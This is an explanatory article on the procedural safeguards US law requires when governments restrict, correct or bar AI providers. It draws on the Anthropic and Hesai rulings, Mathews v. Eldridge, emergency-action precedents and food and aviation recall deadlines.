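# Procedural safeguards when governments correct or restrict AI systems

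## What procedure is owed when a government restricts an AI system, and how is it decided?

Procedural safeguards are the steps a public authority must take when it uses its power against someone: telling them what it proposes to do, showing its evidence, listening to their answer, giving reasons and submitting to court review. Governments now demand information about AI models, order changes to them, bar them from public contracts, have them withdrawn from the market and fine the companies behind them. A restriction order is any binding act of a public authority that limits, changes, withdraws or excludes an AI system, and the provider is the company that develops the system and offers it to others. In the United States, the safeguards owed to a provider, and whether they are owed before the authority acts or only afterwards, depend mostly on rules that judges made in cases about welfare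 recipients, disabled workers, a woman barred from buying liquor and organisations on terrorism lists.

On February 27, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency, in a Truth Social post, to stop using the technology of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. The same day, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the US military could do any business with Anthropic, and he directed his department to designate the firm a supply-chain risk to national security. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Anthropic learned the factual grounds for that designation only after it had gone to court. The judge held that the Constitution entitled the company to a hearing before the designation.

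The idea behind that holding is older than any one constitution and applies more widely. Yeazell (1986), in *Fair Hearing*, reduced it to the belief that people about to be hurt by a decision "have the right to know why and to respond". This belief is hard to turn into a rule for a particular order because orders differ enormously in the burdens they impose and in how urgently an authority may need them.

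### Kinds of restriction order

The table lists seven kinds of restriction, roughly from mild to severe. For each, it shows what a provider could hope to get back if it won its case only after the order took effect.

| Order | What the provider must do or bear | What a later hearing can restore |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for information | Hand over documents, test results or incident reports | Little, if a secret has got out in the meantime |
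| Access for testing | Let officials or their contractors examine the model | Little, for secrets; the model itself stays on sale |
| Corrective order | Change the model, its safeguards or its terms of use | Most of it, once the provider reverses the change |
| Exclusion from government purchasing | Lose the chance to sell to public bodies, and sometimes to their contractors | Eligibility, but not the missed contracts |
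| Withdrawal | Stop offering the model | The right to sell, but not the customers who left |
| Fine | Pay money | Nearly everything, with interest |
| Deletion | Destroy the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts | Nothing, unless a copy survives |

Some of the milder measures in this list are harder to reverse than the severe ones. A court can order the treasury to repay even a very large fine, but it cannot undo the disclosure if a demand for documents exposes a trade secret to competitors. Reversibility matters more than severity in deciding when to hold a hearing, because a later hearing helps only to the extent that it can undo the harm. Withdrawal is harder to reverse than it seems, because providers replace their leading models every few months. A provider that wins back the right to sell a model after a year in court may find that few customers still want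 it.

The ranking also depends on the facts. Anthropic estimated that its exclusion, had it stood, would have cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone. California's main AI safety statute caps fines at $1 million per violation and imposes them only on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine for a single violation is at most 0.2 per cent of a company's annual revenue.

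The right to a hearing arises when officials single out one party and decide something about it. A statute that binds every provider alike, such as one requiring all large AI developers to publish safety documents, does not entitle each developer to a hearing before it takes effect. Any chance the developers had to be heard was in the legislature.

### Who has to go to court

Much depends on which side must sue. In an order-first regime, the authority's order binds the provider at once, and the provider must ask a court to lift it. Anthropic was excluded this way, and the ban stood until the company sued and a judge suspended it with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before the case was decided. In a court-first regime, only a judge can impose a penalty, and the authority must first sue and prove its case.

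Under California's Senate Bill 53, a court must rule before the state can impose penalties. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Its heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which the statute defines as companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and to a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent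 risk of death or serious injury. It may redact trade secrets from what it publishes if it describes what it removed and why. State officials must keep its reports on internal use of its models confidential, which protects the company from a disclosure that a later hearing could not undo.

A company that breaks these duties faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Under California's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, and only through a civil action. A developer that disputes the charge therefore receives a written complaint, sees the state's evidence, answers it through lawyers and gets a decision from a judge who had no part in bringing the case, before it pays anything. These protections are part of ordinary court procedure, so SB 53 did not have to spell them out.

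A court-first regime is slow. A lawsuit suits a penalty for something that has already happened, such as a missing incident report, but not a model that may be doing damage this week. Delay harms the public when the lawsuit comes first and the provider when the order does. The judge's task also differs. In a civil penalty action, the state has to prove the violation. When reviewing an order, an American court mostly asks whether the agency stayed within its powers, followed the required procedure and avoided being "arbitrary" or "capricious", based on the administrative record, the documents the agency had before it when it decided. A provider can therefore lose even if the judge would have decided differently in the agency's place.

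Safeguards inside the agency matter most when an order takes effect before court review, because by the time a court looks at the case, the order has already begun to cause losses and the agency's record is closed.

### The safeguards and their purposes

American lawyers still use a list of procedural safeguards that Henry Friendly, a federal appeals judge in New York, drew up in *Some Kind of Hearing* (1975). It begins with an unbiased tribunal, then notice of the proposed action and its grounds, and then a chance to argue against it. Next come the rights to present evidence and call witnesses, to know the opposing evidence, to cross-examine adverse witnesses, to have a decision based only on the evidence presented, and to have a lawyer. The list also includes a record of the evidence and a written statement of findings and reasons. The only safeguards American law guarantees in every case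 are notice, a chance to be heard and a neutral decision-maker. The rest vary with the circumstances.

For restriction orders on AI systems the list comes down to seven safeguards:

- Notice. The authority tells the provider what it proposes to do and on what grounds, early enough for the provider to answer. Knowing that officials are displeased is not notice in this sense. Anthropic had known for months that the Department of War objected to its contract terms, but it did not know on what facts the department would call it a security risk.
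- Disclosure. The authority shows the provider the evidence on which it relies. Without this the provider has to guess at the case it is answering.
- Hearing. The provider answers, in writing or in person, before someone who will consider the answer.
- Representation. A lawyer or other spokesman may speak for the provider. A large AI company has no trouble finding one; for a small one the scarce person may be an engineer who can explain the model to officials.
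- A neutral decider. Whoever makes the final decision did not make the proposal and has nothing to gain from it.
- Recorded reasons. The authority writes down why it acted and on what evidence, at the time it acts.
- Review. Another body, in the end usually a court, can examine the order and undo it.

Some procedural safeguards can substitute for others. According to *Fair Hearing in Historical Perspective* (1979), Friendly suggested that an appeal to an impartial outsider might make up for other missing safeguards. An agency that cannot hold a full hearing within a day might still have an outsider approve its order.

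The simplest reason for procedural safeguards is accuracy. The provider usually knows more about its model than the authority does, and officials can be wrong about simple things. In its only written analysis, the Department of War assumed that Anthropic could switch off or alter its models during military operations. Anthropic presented evidence in court that it had no such access, and the government did not answer it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that the company could readily have cleared up the misunderstanding if anyone had asked.

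Another reason for a hearing is respect for the party. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote in 1951 of a right to be heard before "being condemned to suffer grievous loss of any kind", and called the principle basic to American society. Officials who hear a person out before refusing them have at least treated that person as someone whose answer counts. It is less clear what a corporation gains from such respect. A corporation has no feelings, but its staff do, and an official statement that a company is an enemy of its country affects the people who work there. An argument for hearing AI providers should probably put little weight on this reason.

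The need for accountability is the same whoever the restricted party is. When an authority has to state its grounds and keep its evidence, judges, legislators and voters can check whether the stated grounds were the real ones. In Anthropic's case, the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum written after two of the three challenged acts. When reasons are written after a decision, a judge has reason to question whether they actually motivated it.

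### Whether any procedure is due at all

Before weighing safeguards, an American court asks whether the Constitution protects what the party stands to lose. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth Amendment forbids the states to do so. Both amendments protect companies as well as people. But many official acts hurt a company without depriving it of liberty or property. For example, an agency that chooses one company's model over another's because it prefers that model takes nothing from the losing company, which never had a right to the contract.

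Fines and deletion orders easily meet this threshold because they take money or destroy something the provider owns. Exclusion from government purchasing is a harder case, for the reason just given. Courts handle it with the "stigma-plus" doctrine, under which damage that officials do to a reputation counts as a loss of liberty if it comes with the loss of a legal right.

Judge Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, traced the doctrine to *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), in which a police chief had posted a notice in every liquor shop in town forbidding the sale of alcohol to a named woman. The Supreme Court held that she should have had notice and a chance to be heard before the posting. Five years later, in *Paul v. Davis*, the Court explained that the legal ban had been critical, because the posting both shamed her and took away a right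 that her neighbours kept. An official insult with no legal consequence does not entitle someone to a hearing under this doctrine.

Hesai, the company in Garcia's case, makes lidar, laser sensors that help cars measure distances to nearby objects. In January 2024 the Secretary of Defense put it on a public list of "Chinese military companies". That October, while Hesai's lawsuit was under way, he withdrew the listing and immediately replaced it with a new one. The government did not dispute that the label stigmatized Hesai. The "plus" came from other statutes, which bar the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security from contracting with a listed company and the Department of Energy from giving it grants or loans. The government objected that Hesai had not named a single contract it wanted and could not get. Garcia answered that the disqualification was itself the loss, because Hesai could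 no longer seek government work on the same footing as everyone else. He did not need to rely on the doctrine's other route, which applies when an official stigma is so severe that it broadly shuts a company out of its trade.

The court of appeals in Washington found that Hesai had a protected interest. Once the Secretary had tentatively decided to list the company, he therefore had to notify it, give it the unclassified material he meant to rely on, and let it respond, at least in writing, before the listing became final, unless he could show a specific need to delay these steps. The Constitution required this even though the statute behind the list does not mention notice. The government argued that omitting these steps had done no harm because Hesai had never said what it would have submitted. Garcia rejected this argument because Hesai had no chance to answer the unclassified evidence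 before the decision, so nobody could know what a proper response might have changed.

Hesai won on procedure. The court sent the case back so that the Secretary could give the company its hearing, and he may then reach the same conclusion as before. He had already put Hesai on a new list in June 2026, while the appeal was pending.

Nine days after the Hesai decision, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied the same reasoning to Anthropic, a domestic company that officials had publicly called an adversary and formally barred from consideration. The doctrine applies when an authority announces a ban and attaches a label. An authority that stops buying from an AI provider without saying so may well owe no hearing, though the provider loses the same sales and never finds out why. The court remarked that the Department of War could enforce its boycott by quietly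 declining to sign future contracts with firms that ignored it. It also noted that some foreign companies have no due process rights, so whether a foreign AI developer could demand a hearing would depend partly on its ties to the United States.

### Two benefits cases, and the test that came out of them

Once a protected interest is at stake, the next question is how much procedure the authority owes and when. Discussion of that question still centers on two Supreme Court decisions about public benefits, issued six years apart.

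The earlier case, *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), concerned welfare recipients in New York City. A caseworker who thought someone no longer qualified first discussed the doubts with the recipient and then consulted a supervisor. If the supervisor agreed, the recipient got a letter with the reasons and had seven days to ask a higher official for a review, with a written statement in support. If that official upheld the decision, payments stopped at once, and a full hearing with witnesses was available only later. Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, did not object to the notice. He found the procedure unconstitutional because recipients could not appear in person, speak for themselves or question the witnesses against them before payments stopped.

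Brennan's reasons all depended on who the recipients were. Cutting off their aid during a dispute could take away "the very means by which to live while he waits". Many of them lacked the education to write a persuasive statement and could not pay someone to write it for them. Someone who speaks in person can see which point troubles the official and address it, while someone writing a letter has to guess. Many cases also depended on whether a witness was telling the truth, which is hard to judge on paper. He therefore required a hearing before termination, with most of the safeguards Friendly would later list: timely notice with reasons, oral argument and evidence, cross-examination, a lawyer if the recipient hired one, an impartial official who had not taken part in the original decision, and a statement of reasons based only on the evidence and the rules. He did not require a full trial,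 so the official need not compile a complete record or write a full opinion. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, objected to the expense of adding these procedures to a system that already supported more than nine million people and constantly added and removed names.

In his opinion, Brennan listed people who could usually survive a wrongful decision while they contested it, including "the blacklisted government contractor," a phrase that bears directly on AI providers.

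George Eldridge's case came to the Court in 1976. He had received federal disability benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and a bad back. In March 1972 the state agency sent him a questionnaire. After obtaining reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, it wrote to him that it had tentatively concluded his disability had ended. It gave its reasons and invited him to send more evidence. Eldridge replied that he had arthritis of the spine rather than a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence to establish his disability. The agency stopped his benefits anyway. He could still have asked for reconsideration, then an oral hearing before an administrative law judge, and finally judicial review. Instead he went straight to court and argued that he was owed the oral hearing before his benefits were stopped.

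Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, rejected that argument and set out the balance that American courts have used ever since, now known as the Mathews test. A court weighs three things:

1. the private interest that the official action will affect;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistaken decision, and the probable value of additional safeguards in reducing it;
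3. the government's interest, including the money and staff time that additional safeguards would take.

On the private interest, Powell reasoned that workers did not have to be poor to receive disability benefits, so a worker who lost them was less likely than a welfare recipient to be left with nothing. He conceded that the hardship could still be serious. More than a year passed between the end of payments and a decision after a hearing. Brennan wrote in dissent that during that time a lender foreclosed on the Eldridge family's home, creditors took back their furniture, and Eldridge, his wife and their children slept in one bed.

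Powell's best argument concerned the risk of error. Whether someone is too disabled to work depends mostly on doctors' reports, X-rays and laboratory tests, which can be presented as well in writing as orally, and Eldridge's representative could see the whole file. The other side pointed to how often reviewers overturned the agency. That rate depended heavily on the denominator. Reviewers reversed 58.6 per cent of the reconsideration decisions that claimants appealed, and 12.2 per cent of all adverse decisions, including uncontested ones. About three quarters of the reversals in the second figure came at the reconsideration stage, where the median wait was only two months. Without them, the rate was 3.3 per cent. Powell called the rates relevant but not controlling, because a reversal did not prove that the first decision had been wrong on the evidence then available. Claimants could submit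 new evidence at every stage, and in 30 to 40 per cent of the appealed cases they underwent fresh medical examinations.

Powell did not pursue the opposite problem, that wrongful decisions nobody appeals are never counted as errors. The lower percentages may therefore understate the mistakes as easily as the highest one overstates them.

On the public interest, he wrote that nobody could predict the cost of hearings on demand, especially since claimants would keep their benefits while they waited and so have a strong incentive to request one. He also gave "substantial weight" to the good-faith judgment of the officials in charge that their procedures were fair.

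Before his benefits stopped, Eldridge received notice, reasons, access to the file through a representative, and the chance to answer in writing. The Court denied him a live hearing with witnesses at that stage. He still had a prior hearing on paper, in the ordinary sense of notice and a chance to respond before the order takes effect. So the Mathews test does not give governments a general licence to act without warning. Brennan's remark about blacklisted contractors and the 2026 decision for Hesai also conflict less than they seem to, because a contractor can wait for an oral hearing but may still be entitled to written notice before the restriction takes effect.

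A large AI provider looks more like Eldridge than like the welfare recipients. It can argue its case in writing, it employs experts, and the evidence about a model consists largely of test results, logs and technical documents. On Powell's reasoning, a written exchange will usually be enough. The case for an oral hearing is stronger when the authority acts because it cannot trust the company, since credibility is then the issue, and that was one of Brennan's reasons for insisting on oral testimony. It is also stronger for some small providers. A few volunteers who maintain an open model may have no lawyer and no money to wait out a dispute, and both justices said that the procedure must fit "the capacities and circumstances of those who are to be heard".

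### A worked example

The Mathews test assigns no units to its three factors, and judges do not calculate with it. The following example and its numbers are invented, but they show how the factors weigh against each other.

An authority suspects that a popular AI model has a flaw which attackers could use against hospitals, and wants the model withdrawn. It can order the withdrawal today and hear the provider afterwards, or hear the provider first. Let e1 be the chance that an order made without a hearing is mistaken because the danger is not real, and e2 the chance of such a mistake after a hearing. A mistaken order causes a loss L. The hearing takes d days and costs C. The chance that the danger is real is q = 1 − e1. If it is real, r is the chance of an attack on any one day, and H is the harm an attack would cause.

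Acting first carries an expected loss of e1 × L. Hearing first carries a smaller loss from mistakes, e2 × L, but adds the cost of the hearing and the chance that disaster comes while everyone is still talking, which is roughly q × r × d × H. The authority should therefore hear the provider first if

(e1 − e2) × L > q × r × d × H + C.

Suppose e1 = 0.3, e2 = 0.1, L = $50 million, r = 0.001, d = 10, H = $1 billion and C = $0.5 million. The left side is 0.2 × $50 million, or $10 million. The right side is 0.7 × 0.001 × 10 × $1 billion, or $7 million, plus $0.5 million for the hearing, for a total of $7.5 million. The left side is larger, so the authority should hear the provider first. If the possible harm is $10 billion instead, the right side is $70.5 million and the authority should act at once.

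The length of a hearing deserves as much attention as the size of the harm. If the harm is $1 billion, a hearing is worth holding if it takes 13 days but not if it takes 14. If the harm is $10 billion, ten days is far too long, but a one-day hearing would bring the right side back to $7.5 million. That hearing would be worth holding if it cut the chance of a mistake by more than 15 percentage points, compared with the 20 assumed for the longer version. An authority that has prepared a fast procedure can therefore hold a hearing in some cases where an authority with a slow one would have to act first.

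The sum leaves out several things. It treats L as fixed, although a prompt later hearing would reduce the loss from a mistaken withdrawal by shortening it, while no later hearing could reduce the loss from a deletion order. It counts orders made by mistake but not orders wrongly withheld, which may happen if a provider with good lawyers talks officials out of one. It assumes that the order works, which it may not if others already have copies of the model. It also ignores what the provider does during the delay. One company might repair the flaw within the week, while another might use the warning to hide evidence. The government raised a similar worry about advance warning against Hesai, saying that listed companies would disguise their ownership if warned, but lost on the point because it could not explain how this would happen in Hesai's case. L omits losses to hospitals and businesses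 that depend on the model unless someone adds them, and the sum has no term for respect or accountability.

The biggest problem is estimating the numbers. A tenfold change in H reversed the answer, and for most of the dangers that worry governments, nobody can estimate H to within a factor of ten. Whoever supplies that figure largely decides the case, and a provider would want to dispute it at a hearing. The error rate is no easier to estimate. Powell wrote that due process rules should follow the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", and he could draw his percentages from a programme with about 3.7 million beneficiaries. Restriction orders on AI systems are few and unlike one another, so if an authority puts its own e1 at 0.1 instead of 0.3, nobody can check that figure against past cases.

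## When may an authority act first and hear objections later?

American courts normally require a hearing before an order takes away something the Constitution protects. As Garcia put it in the Hesai case, the hearing must come before the final loss unless there are "exigent circumstances", meaning an emergency. This exception is much older than the Mathews test. Judges first applied it to public health and later extended it to misleading labels, horse racing and banking, where the danger was less immediate. As they extended it, they paid more attention to the later hearing and how long it could be delayed.

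### Rotten food and a misleading booklet

In October 1906, health inspectors went to a cold-storage warehouse in Chicago and demanded 47 barrels of poultry, which they said had gone bad and would be destroyed. A city ordinance required inspectors to seize and destroy rotten food at once, without a hearing for the owner. The warehouse company refused, saying the poultry was wholesome and would stay that way for three months in cold storage. The inspectors then shut down the whole warehouse, which held about $2 million worth of goods on an average day, and threatened to arrest anyone who moved goods in or out.

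The company sued and lost in the U.S. Supreme Court, in *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* (1908). Justice Rufus Peckham held that the owner could have its hearing afterwards, by suing the inspectors for the value of the poultry. The inspectors could not rely on their own finding in that lawsuit. They would have to convince a jury that the food had been unfit to eat; otherwise they would have to pay for it. The company argued that cold storage had removed any emergency. Peckham replied that someone would have to guard the poultry until the hearing, perhaps for a long time and at some expense, and that the guard might fail. He left it largely to the legislature to decide which kinds of danger were urgent enough to justify acting before a hearing.

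The company's lawyers had also objected that destroying the poultry would destroy the only proof that it was good. Peckham did not address this directly, although making the inspectors prove their case partly answers it. A provider would have the same difficulty if an authority deleted the only copy of its model, and its remedy would be weaker than the one Peckham had in mind. A company that challenges a federal order under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute for suits against US agencies, can get the order set aside but cannot recover damages.

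Peckham said the closure of the warehouse seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible", though the company's lawyer had not pressed the point and the Court did not need to decide it. The inspectors' suspicions about 47 barrels gave them no reason to stop the trade in everything else.

*Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950) concerned a company that distributed Nutrilite, a harmless food supplement made of alfalfa, watercress, parsley, vitamins and minerals. The government objected to the sales booklet, *How to Get Well and Stay Well*. One version claimed that Nutrilite had cured or greatly helped a long list of ailments, including ulcers, deafness and lack of ambition. Federal law normally allowed only one seizure case at a time over the same misleading label, but it allowed several at once if officials found probable cause to believe that the label would materially mislead buyers to their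 harm. Officials could make that finding without a hearing. The government made eleven seizures between September and December 1948.

The U.S. Supreme Court allowed the seizures. Justice William O. Douglas conceded that they could irreparably damage a business, but he wrote that an indictment can also ruin a person before trial, and nobody is entitled to a hearing before an indictment. The officials' finding had no effect until the Attorney General chose to sue, and the company would then get a full trial. Douglas thought a hearing at some stage was enough where only property was at stake.

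Justice Robert Jackson dissented. The trial court had found, on a 1,500-page record, that the government brought many cases to harass the company and damage its business before any court could rule. There was also no emergency, since the agency had known about the product for years. The majority did not respond to these findings. Justice Frankfurter agreed with the majority about the law but sided with Jackson because he could not answer Jackson's argument.

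Later courts have been stricter than Douglas's formula, which by itself would let an authority seize a product over a misleading advertisement and leave the company to try to recover its losses afterwards. By the 1970s the Supreme Court was saying that officials could postpone a hearing only in "extraordinary situations". *Ewing* also offers less support to an authority that issues a restriction order by itself, because every seizure in *Ewing* opened a lawsuit and so involved a court from the start.

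### How soon the later hearing must come

John Barchi trained harness racehorses in New York. On June 22, 1976, his horse Be Alert finished second at Monticello Raceway, and two days later an official told him that a urine test had found a drug. Barchi said he was innocent, and two lie-detector tests supported him. On July 8 the official suspended his licence for 15 days, starting on July 10. The state's rules presumed that the trainer had either drugged the horse or carelessly let someone else do it, unless he showed otherwise. Barchi could demand a hearing, but the statute set no date for it. The racing board had 30 days after the hearing to decide, and the suspension stayed in force throughout.

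In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that New York could suspend Barchi, a harness racing trainer, before giving him a full hearing. The state had a real interest in honest racing, and it had probable cause because a horse he trained had tested positive for a drug and the rules presumed the trainer responsible. It did not have to resolve conflicts in the evidence before suspending him. But it had to hold and finish a hearing afterward "without appreciable delay", and New York's statute did not ensure this. Barchi could easily have served his entire 15-day suspension before anyone had to prove anything against him. Justice Byron White saw little or no public interest in delaying the hearing once the suspension had begun, since the state also benefited from finding out quickly whether a trainer was honest.

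All nine justices agreed that Barchi should have had a prompt later hearing. Four of them, led by Justice Brennan, declined to endorse suspending him before a hearing. Brennan noted that the officials had waited 16 days after the test, which was hard to reconcile with an emergency. The majority thought the 16 days supported the suspension, because investigators had used them to give Barchi more than one chance to tell his side. Because he had received something close to a prior hearing, though an informal one, *Barchi* is weak authority for an order that arrives with no warning.

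Under a New York law that took effect two months after Barchi's suspension, an agency may suspend a licence before a hearing only if it finds that public health, safety or welfare "imperatively requires emergency action" and includes that finding in the order. A state appeals court soon annulled a racetrack veterinarian's suspension because the board had made no such finding.

The U.S. Supreme Court again considered how long a hearing may be delayed in *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988). Mallen was president of a small bank in Kanawha, Iowa. In December 1986 a grand jury indicted him for making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that insures bank deposits. In January the FDIC suspended him without a hearing. He requested a hearing four days after receiving the order, and the agency scheduled it for 19 days after his request.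 Before that date he went to court, arguing that the whole process was too slow.

The banking statute gave a suspended officer 30 days to request a hearing. The agency had to hold the hearing within 30 days of the request and announce its decision within 60 days of the hearing, so an officer might wait 90 days from the request for a decision. Congress added these deadlines in 1978, after a court struck down an earlier version of the law that gave officers no hearing before or after suspension.

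A unanimous Court accepted the 90 days. Justice John Paul Stevens said that the permissible delay depends on how much the delay hurts the person, why the government needs it, and how likely it is that the first decision was wrong. The last factor weighed most heavily against Mallen. A grand jury independent of the FDIC had already found probable cause to believe he had committed a felony. The indictment had also done most of the damage to his reputation before the agency acted. His suspension would last as long as the criminal case, so a decision within 90 days could still help him, whereas Barchi faced a short penalty that would run out before his hearing.

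Stevens added that a suspended banker may also benefit if officials take their time, because an agency still in doubt will probably leave the suspension in place. That is a good reason to let the banker postpone the hearing, as the statute already did, but a poor reason to let the agency delay it.

The U.S. Supreme Court later relied on *Mallen* in *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), where it allowed a state to suspend a tenured public employee without pay or a prior hearing. Criminal charges again provided the independent check. Orders restricting AI systems usually lack such a check, because the officials who suspect a danger are often the ones who order the remedy. An authority could come closer to the banking model if an outside laboratory reproduced the flaw before anyone signed the order.

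### Deadlines in food and aviation law

Constitutional phrases such as "without appreciable delay" leave room for argument. Some statutes give dates instead. The power to recall dangerous food, in section 350l of the U.S. Code's *Title 21*, works as follows:

1. The Secretary of Health and Human Services finds a reasonable probability that a food is adulterated, or has a misleading label of a specified kind, and that it will cause serious harm to health or death.
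2. The Secretary gives the company an opportunity to stop distributing the food and recall it voluntarily. The Secretary may set a time limit for this, and the statute does not fix a minimum.
3. If the company refuses or misses the limit, the Secretary may order it to stop distribution immediately and to warn others in the supply chain. The Secretary may confine the order to certain areas or markets if that is safe.
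4. The company gets an opportunity for an informal hearing as soon as possible, and no later than two days after the order.
5. After that opportunity, the Secretary either orders a recall with a timetable, or changes or cancels the order if the grounds are inadequate.

Only the head of the Food and Drug Administration may order or cancel a recall. The company has to stop selling the food at once, but it does not have to pull it back from shops and customers until it has had a chance to object. An authority could treat an AI model the same way, by freezing new access immediately and leaving permanent withdrawal until after a hearing.

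The food statute sets a deadline for the hearing but none for the decision that follows, so a company could argue its case on the second day and then wait for a ruling. A separate duty to report to Congress every year makes up for this a little. The report must cover the orders issued and describe any case where no test confirmed that the food was adulterated. Over time, these reports could give a rough idea of how often emergency orders are mistaken, which nobody can yet estimate for AI.

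The two-day limit is unusually short. The U.S. Code allows ten days for cosmetics. *Notification, nondistribution, and recall of controlled substances* also allows ten, but requires that the company have a chance to consult with the agency before the order.

Aviation law deals separately with the claim of an emergency. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend or revoke the certificates that people and companies need to fly or run an airline. Normally it must first tell the holder the charges and hear the answer. An appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, then puts the order on hold ("suspensive effect"). In an emergency, the order takes effect immediately. Under another part of the U.S. Code, the FAA may issue emergency orders without notice, but its orders must include the facts it relies on.

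The U.S. Code's *Title 49, §44709* sets deadlines for challenging an emergency order. If a pilot receives an order on June 1, she must give up her certificate and has 48 hours, until June 3, to ask the NTSB to review whether there really is an emergency. If she asks on June 3, the board must rule by June 8. According to the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*, her appeal against the order itself is due within ten days of service, so by June 11. If she files on the last day, the board must decide by August 10. She can then go to court, though the judges must accept the board's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

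The quick review of the emergency dates from 2000. Before then, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code (2009), the FAA only had to advise the board that there was an emergency, and its order took effect. Congress changed this after the FAA took action against Bob Hoover, a famous airshow pilot. AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”* reported that 24 people applied for the new review in its first six months and none got an order put on hold, and it concluded that the reform had failed. Twenty-four applications are too few to settle that. If one in ten normally succeeded, there would still be about an 8 per cent chance that 24 in a row would fail. The FAA may also have been declaring emergencies only when they were justified. Even so, a quick review that never stops an order does little for the person who has lost a licence.

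### Security listings

In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected governments' frequent argument that national security is urgent by its nature. Garcia used the case as his main precedent in *Hesai*. The Secretary of State had designated two organisations as a single foreign terrorist organisation without hearing them first. The court held that she should have warned them once she had tentatively decided on the designation, shown them her unclassified evidence and let them answer at least in writing. Security could justify withholding secret evidence, but the government could postpone the other steps until after the designation only if it had a "particularized" reason why an earlier warning would do harm in this case.

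In 2010 the same court applied this rule again to one of those two organisations, the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, which wanted the State Department to remove its designation. The department had let the group submit evidence but had not shown it the unclassified evidence against it until the decision was final. The court found this inadequate because the group could not rebut evidence it had not seen. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the court extended the same protections to a company after the President had prohibited its acquisition of four others on security grounds.

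Another appeals court, covering the western states, decided *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury* in 2012. The Treasury had frozen an Oregon charity's assets while it investigated, and about seven months later it designated the charity as a supporter of terrorism. The court found that the Treasury had not given adequate notice of its reasons, but upheld the designation because it was confident that a fair procedure would have led to the same result. A provider that proves a violation may therefore still lose if the judges think the evidence against it is strong.

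In August 2026 *Hesai* applied the Washington court's rule to the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Before a listing becomes final, the company must get notice of the unclassified material behind it and a meaningful chance to respond. Garcia was not persuaded by the government's fear that a warned company would disguise its ownership, partly because Hesai was publicly traded and partly because it was already on the list. The company had known for months of the Secretary's interest, so a warning about the second listing would have given it no obvious new reason to hide anything. But knowing about the first listing did not make up for the missing notice, because the second rested on additional grounds and evidence.

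The Constitution entitled Hesai to a hearing before it was listed, but Hesai won one only after 22 months on the list under the October 2024 decision. The court left the listing in force while the Secretary corrected his mistake, as it had in the two Iranian cases because of the security concerns involved. If courts regularly do this, an official who skips the prior hearing risks little more than having to hold one later.

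### The conditions for acting first

Three conditions recur in these cases, though not every case satisfies all of them. There should be a specific reason why the order cannot wait, the order should go no further than that reason requires, and a hearing should follow promptly. Under *Barchi* and *Mallen*, officials also need reliable evidence from the start, such as a laboratory test or an indictment.

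The cases differ most on urgency. Peckham did not require the inspectors to prove that the 47 barrels posed an emergency, but Garcia required the Secretary to explain why Hesai in particular could not be warned. The difference may be who decided that waiting was dangerous. In Chicago, lawmakers had already decided that inspectors should destroy rotten food at once, and Congress had made a similar judgment about indicted bankers. The statute behind the Chinese military list does not mention hearings, so the Secretary had to give the reason himself. An authority that restricts an AI model under a general security power is in the same position. A legislature could give it more freedom by defining the emergency in advance, although *Barchi* suggests that courts would still require a prompt later hearing.

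A narrow order does less damage if it is wrong. An authority could take the 47 barrels and leave the warehouse open. Similarly, if a model is dangerous because of one tool it can operate, an authority can order the provider to switch off that tool and leave the model on sale.

A business may not survive until the later hearing, even if that hearing is prompt by legal standards. Brennan made this point in *Barchi*. When the state suspends a trainer even briefly, the horses' owners move them to another stable and often leave them there, even if the trainer wins the hearing. Customers who have built products on an AI model may also switch providers and not return. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider loses 1 per cent of its remaining customers on each day of a withdrawal. It would lose 2 per cent after two days (the limit for a food hearing), about half after 70 days (the longest wait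 in the aviation example) and about 60 per cent after 90 days (the time allowed in banking). A small provider with one product might lose its customers much faster.

This objection rules out a banking timetable for most withdrawals of AI models, but it does not rule out acting first, because people exposed to a real and close danger may not recover either. Brennan himself said only that the full hearing must come while the irreparable harm "can still be avoided", whether before the suspension or immediately after it. In practice that means deciding within days whether the order should stay in force, with more time for the full case. Compensation would also help. In a Massachusetts case that Peckham relied on, officials killed a horse because they believed it had glanders, a contagious disease. The judges said that a statute could provide for paying the owner if the horse turned out to be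 healthy.

The government's best argument for secrecy is that a warning can defeat the purpose of the order. The Supreme Court accepted this argument in *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974), which the government cited against Hesai. Officials had seized a yacht without notice, and if warned, the owner could have moved, hidden or destroyed it. Money in a bank account is even easier to move, so the Treasury had a better reason to freeze the Oregon charity's assets without warning than the Pentagon had to list Hesai without warning.

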